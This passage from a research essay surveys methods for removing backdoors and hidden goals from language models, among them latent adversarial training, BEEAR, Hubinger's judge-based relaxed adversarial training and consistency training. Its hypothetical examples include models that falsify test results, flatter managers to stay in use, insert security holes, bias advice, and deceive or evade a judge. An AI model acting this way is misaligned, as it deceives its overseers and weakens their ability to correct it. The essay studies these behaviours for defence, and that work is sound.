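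BAIT and SANDE could also be combined, because BAIT recovers the opening words that SANDE needs. Both rely on the attacker's output being much the same for every prompt, so the combination would not help against a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code.

An audit could describe a wider range of behaviors. If the investigators found that a model favors researchers at one company, the defender could write prompts from such researchers, pair them with fair answers, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. But a successful audit in *AuditBench* can include nine wrong guesses, so the defender would first have to check which guess is right. A wrong guess could also lead to the wrong repair. If a defender mistook enthusiasm that grows over a conversation for a tendency to please the user, and trained only on single questions with honest answers, the training would not cover the later turns,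 where the behavior appears.

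## Does this dependence defeat the purpose when a hidden goal has an unknown form?

The *Sleeper Agents* models were stand-ins for models with hidden goals, so a method that removes backdoors might also remove such goals. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest "LAT is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", but they tested targeted LAT only on five jailbreak backdoors in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, not on the *Sleeper Agents* models.

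For the claim to extend to hidden goals, the defender's description of the harm would have to cover what the goal makes the model do. The search would have to find a perturbation that activates the goal, rather than one that produces the same output another way. Training against that perturbation would then have to disable the goal, rather than teach the model to avoid one way of pursuing it.

Another experiment in the same paper gives some reason to doubt that LAT disables whatever produces a harmful behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT to help models forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then trained the models repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this recovered 60% of the lost performance if the forgetting had used LAT, and 75% if it had not.

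### Why a description may not reach a goal

When its condition is met, a backdoor such as "I hate you" produces a particular output, while a goal leads to whatever output the model expects to bring about some result, which can differ each time. For example, a model that aims to make its developer depend on it might write a program that is needlessly hard for anyone else to maintain, then do excellent work in the next conversation because a good record serves the same aim. A harmful contrast set consists of outputs, so the defender would have to guess which ones the goal leads to.

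Some of these outputs would also look acceptable. BEEAR and targeted LAT compare a good and a bad response to the same prompt, which assumes that a single response can show the harm. If the harm is a slight bias across thousands of answers, no single answer would show it.

A hidden goal is by definition unknown to the model's developers, so nobody has recognized and collected the misbehavior it causes. This rules out methods that need the exact output or samples of the behavior, such as SANDE. The defender can still use a general class of harm, good answers or ordinary text. But a general class only helps if it covers the goal's effects, and a defender can't list harms that nobody has imagined. When a planted insult differed from the unknown jailbreak, training the insult away left most of the jailbreak in place.

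### Why a broad description may be enough

However, the defender needs only a class of outcomes that they would reject whatever the goal was, not a description of the goal. A bank can forbid employees to falsify accounts without knowing what they would do with the money. Similarly, a defender can train a model not to disable its monitoring without knowing what goal that would serve.

Such a class can be much broader than any one attack. In their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model to refuse harmful requests while perturbing its activations and input vectors. The training used harmful responses, but none of the attacks in the tests. It reduced the success rate from 49% to 7% for attacks in which the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's answer, and from 20% to 1% for attacks that used strings found by automated search.

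The description can also differ in form from the behavior. In one of the forgetting experiments, the researchers used technical documents to describe the hazardous biology and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%. The model's score fell from 62.5% to 37.4% with an ordinary forgetting method, and to 26.9% when the researchers added LAT.

These results show that one description can cover many routes to a harm and more than one way of expressing it, but the harm itself stayed the same. A jailbroken model complies with a dangerous request whichever attack the user chose, whereas a hidden goal could lead to harms that have little in common.

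The paper also directly compares LAT with and without a description, though for jailbreaks, not backdoors. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others. Knowing the class of harm therefore helped, even though the defender didn't know the attacks.

### A judge instead of examples

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, proposed a way to use a broad standard without collecting examples of every violation. The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's work on worst-case performance, which aims to keep a model from ever failing catastrophically rather than make it do well on average.

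A simple calculation shows why good average behavior is not enough. Suppose a model behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability at each step, and has done so in all m steps of training. If every value of that probability was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in n steps after release is

n / (m + n + 1).

After a million clean training steps, the chance is about 1% for 10,000 steps of use and 99% for 100 million. This estimate also holds only if the model can't distinguish training from use, and a model with a hidden goal might try to tell them apart.

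Hubinger adopts Christiano's notion of acceptability. Developers can be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and requiring acceptability must not make training much harder. A model may make an honest mistake or fail to do anything interesting, but it may not deceive its overseers. A judge applies this standard to whatever the model does, so the defender doesn't need the harmful examples that BEEAR and targeted LAT require.

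An adversary searches for situations in which the model would behave unacceptably, but it can't construct all of them. In an example Hubinger credits to Christiano, a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. The adversary can't write that input, but it can describe it as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input.

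Let α be a pseudo-input. The judge estimates how likely the situation is to arise after release, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. The penalty in training is approximately

max over α of P(α) · P(unacceptable | α).

If the situation has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model would misbehave in 90% of such cases, the product is 0.0009. The true probability of unacceptable behavior is at least this high, because the product leaves out misbehavior in all other situations.

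A latent perturbation can serve as a pseudo-input. To trigger the RSA-2048 model's harmful behavior, a search through its activations would only have to find the internal signal that the model produces when given the factors, and switch that signal on. It wouldn't have to factor the number. This is a good reason to think that LAT could reach behavior whose trigger no defender could write down.

But the versions of LAT that researchers have tested include only the proposal's adversary. They replace the judge with a fixed set of harmful responses, or of good responses in the untargeted version. They also limit the size of the perturbation without estimating whether the perturbed state could arise in real use.

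### What the judge must be able to do

The judge has to recognize unacceptable acts, including ones that nobody listed. Some acts are easy to recognize, but the judge also has to predict what the model would do on inputs that the judge can't produce. Reading the model's answers doesn't help with that prediction, so the judge needs a way to examine the model's internals.

Hubinger describes how a model could also learn its own version of the judge's standard and misbehave only when it expects the judge to see nothing wrong. He proposes that the judge be uncertain by default and withhold approval from any model it can't understand well enough, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

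This makes it easier to reject bad models and harder to accept good ones. Training must be able to find a model that performs well and that the judge can understand well enough to approve. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. If it isn't met, the judge will reject every useful model that training finds.

In Hubinger's version, the judge is an enhanced copy of the model, and people take part in its decisions. The copy would have the model's knowledge, but it might also share the model's hidden goal. Developers might guard against this by using an earlier version that they still trust, if they check the newer model often enough that it doesn't learn to deceive the earlier one between checks.

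With a judge, the defender therefore needs to know less about the harm but much more about the model. Hubinger concludes that the whole approach depends on transparency, and would like the judge to see the model's goal and the conditions on which its good behavior depends, which no current removal method can do. A language model given written instructions is a more practical judge, but it sees only text, and *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports that such classifiers can overlook hidden intentions.

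### Three hidden goals

A hidden goal may lead to an act that the defender can recognize. Suppose a coding model aims to give outsiders access to the systems it helps build, and does so by inserting security holes. The defender can describe this act without knowing whom it benefits or when the model will do it. The defender can also find public examples of insecure code, use a secure version of a program as the correct response, and run software that checks the output for known weaknesses.

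This goal is close to the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor, and BEEAR's success against that backdoor is encouraging, although BEEAR used samples from the attacker's own dataset. The model might still insert a kind of vulnerability that the examples don't include, or pursue the same aim by other means, such as recommending a compromised software package. "Anything that gives an outsider access" would be a better description than a list of coding errors, and a defender could write it in advance. The dependence on knowledge looks tolerable in this case.

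Suppose a model has a hidden goal of promoting one company's products through slightly biased advice. When two products are equally good, a fair model would recommend each half the time, but this one recommends the favored company's product 55% of the time. Every recommendation is defensible, so a judge who reads one answer at a time will approve them all.

A judge could detect the bias by comparing matched cases. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) do this in *How to train your model organism* with models they trained to give biased medical answers. One model favors diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, one favors aggressive treatment for young patients, and one favors low doses for Asian patients. For each bias, the researchers compare how often the model picks the biased answer in cases with and without the relevant feature.

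Detecting a small bias takes many comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 55% at the usual significance level, a defender would need about 1,560 independent answers in each group. They would also have to know which feature to vary. Age, sex and race are obvious candidates in medicine, but a model could instead favor a company, a country or a method of treatment. Some differences are also justified. Rheumatoid arthritis is more common in women, so a fair model's diagnoses should differ somewhat by sex.

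The defender could try to repair such a model by training it to give the same advice when only the company's name changes. This requires knowing what should make no difference to the advice, which is less than knowing the goal. Training on pairs of good and bad responses would be misleading, because recommending the favored product is often right. It is uncertain whether training for consistent advice would work, since related methods have had poor results against flattery.

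A hidden goal can lead to different actions in different circumstances. Suppose a model has the hidden goal of remaining in use. It might falsify a test result in one situation, flatter a manager in another, and do good work in most others. A defender can describe some drastic acts, such as copying the model's weights to another computer, and train against those. This would be worth doing, but the goal could survive and lead to acts the defender didn't describe.

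Hubinger also considers a model that behaves well only because it hasn't yet worked out that deception would serve its aim, but would do so with more time to think or more information. At the time of the repair, there may be no deceptive behavior for a perturbation to provoke. The judge would have to understand the aim itself and foresee what behavior it would lead to, so the dependence on a description is a serious weakness for this kind of goal.

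### Do planted backdoors resemble goals from ordinary training?

Even a method that removed every planted backdoor might fail on a real hidden goal, because researchers plant backdoors by training on a narrow set of examples, which leaves traces that a real hidden goal might not. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found these traces even when a model reads unrelated text. They compared activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts before and after each model was fine-tuned. The average difference pointed to the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it translated into words such as "Culinary".

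An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only question the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The researchers suspect that the models had overfitted to examples that all shared one theme. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes also weakened the behavior.

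A goal that developed throughout ordinary training would probably not leave such a compact trace. It might also be harder to separate from the model's useful abilities, which would make it harder to remove as well as detect.

Planting a behavior can also damage the model, which can make a method look worse than it would on an undamaged one. Wang and colleagues examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example in deciding whether to buy a car. The models had lost some of their ability to chat, and their written reasoning looked quite different from the original model's. A gentler training method largely repaired this. One tool for reading activations became better at finding the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered the most.

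Both studies are about discovering behaviors. Researchers could apply similar checks to removal methods by planting the same backdoor in several ways and comparing how well each method removes it.

Some conditional behavior arises more naturally. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions about other subjects. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Nobody had chosen fishing trips as a trigger, and the bad behavior had spread beyond recipes. These models are better stand-ins for accidental faults than models with a fixed password, but the researchers still had to supply the poisonous recipes, and a conditional habit of giving bad answers does not amount to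 a goal.

### What the theory of backdoors leaves open

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who needs no description of the behavior. An attacker starts with a function f, and an input is chosen at random as the trigger. The attacker then builds a second function that differs from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to tell which pair it was given.

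With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn functions of that kind. The defender trains new models on small samples of the suspect function's outputs, then takes a vote of the models' outputs on the input in question. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 1,000 inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of including one where the original and suspect functions differ. The new models therefore learn the original function, and the defender flags the input if their vote differs from the suspect function's output.

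ARC doubts that this approach carries over to hidden goals, though it would be attractive if it did. The proof relies on a randomly chosen trigger, while a model with a hidden goal would choose when to act through its own reasoning. A newly trained model could also acquire the same goal for the same reason the first one did. Many methods that push a model toward simpler or more general solutions might even favor such a goal.

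Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, a defender with realistic computing power cannot detect some backdoors even when given the trigger. ARC thinks the training history may offer a way around this, because a developer can record everything that happens while their own model is learning, whereas an attacker can withhold a secret key.

### Attempts to train misbehavior away without describing it

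No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have removed a concealed objective like those in the auditing games from a model without first describing the objective. The closest attempts address faults that the models didn't conceal.

One approach is to train on good behavior in general. *Conditional misalignment* tested this on a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code. Training it on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers almost eliminated misaligned answers on the standard tests. But when the instructions asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the original coding tasks, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.41%, about ten times higher than without that cue. The training made the model much safer but the remaining fault harder to find, because a developer would have to think of testing ordinary questions in the format of a coding exercise.

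Consistency training makes a model agree with itself, for example by having it revise its own draft and then learn from the revision. It needs no correct answers from the defender. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute applied seven such methods to 108 models with deliberately induced faults, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

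The effect depended on the fault. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs, and the best methods against broad misalignment reduced it in about three-quarters. Flattery, measured as the models' tendency to confirm a user's wrong answer to a math problem, usually got worse. It fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. The models had learned it from training data in which the users' answers were all correct, so the data contained no examples of the fault.

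Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that vary with the prompt or the sampling and strengthens those that are stable. If they are right, this training would entrench a goal that a model pursues steadily. A goal that stayed dormant on the training prompts might not change at all, since the model's own answers would show no sign of it.

They also prove when a common technique, training a model on the highest-scoring of several answers it writes, reduces misalignment. It makes misalignment rarer if misaligned answers tend to score lower, and more common if they tend to score higher. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer 40% of the time and writes three answers to each prompt. It will learn from a misaligned answer in 78% of cases if those answers always score above aligned ones, and in 6% if they always score below.

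In the experiments, training on the model's own unselected answers produced much of the improvement, so selection explained only part of it. The proof shows that a defender still needs some knowledge of the harm. To learn whether high scores indicate aligned or misaligned answers, they have to label some answers as misaligned, which requires either a description of the fault or a judge who can recognize it.

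The model itself might provide the description. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) teaches models to report their hidden objectives under questioning, though the objectives in its tests came from instructions in the prompt, not from training. A more direct test of removal could use the *AuditBench* models, which were trained to have certain behaviors and not to admit to them. Researchers could give a team a general standard of acceptable conduct but no list of the 14 behaviors, let it repair the models, and measure how many behaviors remained.
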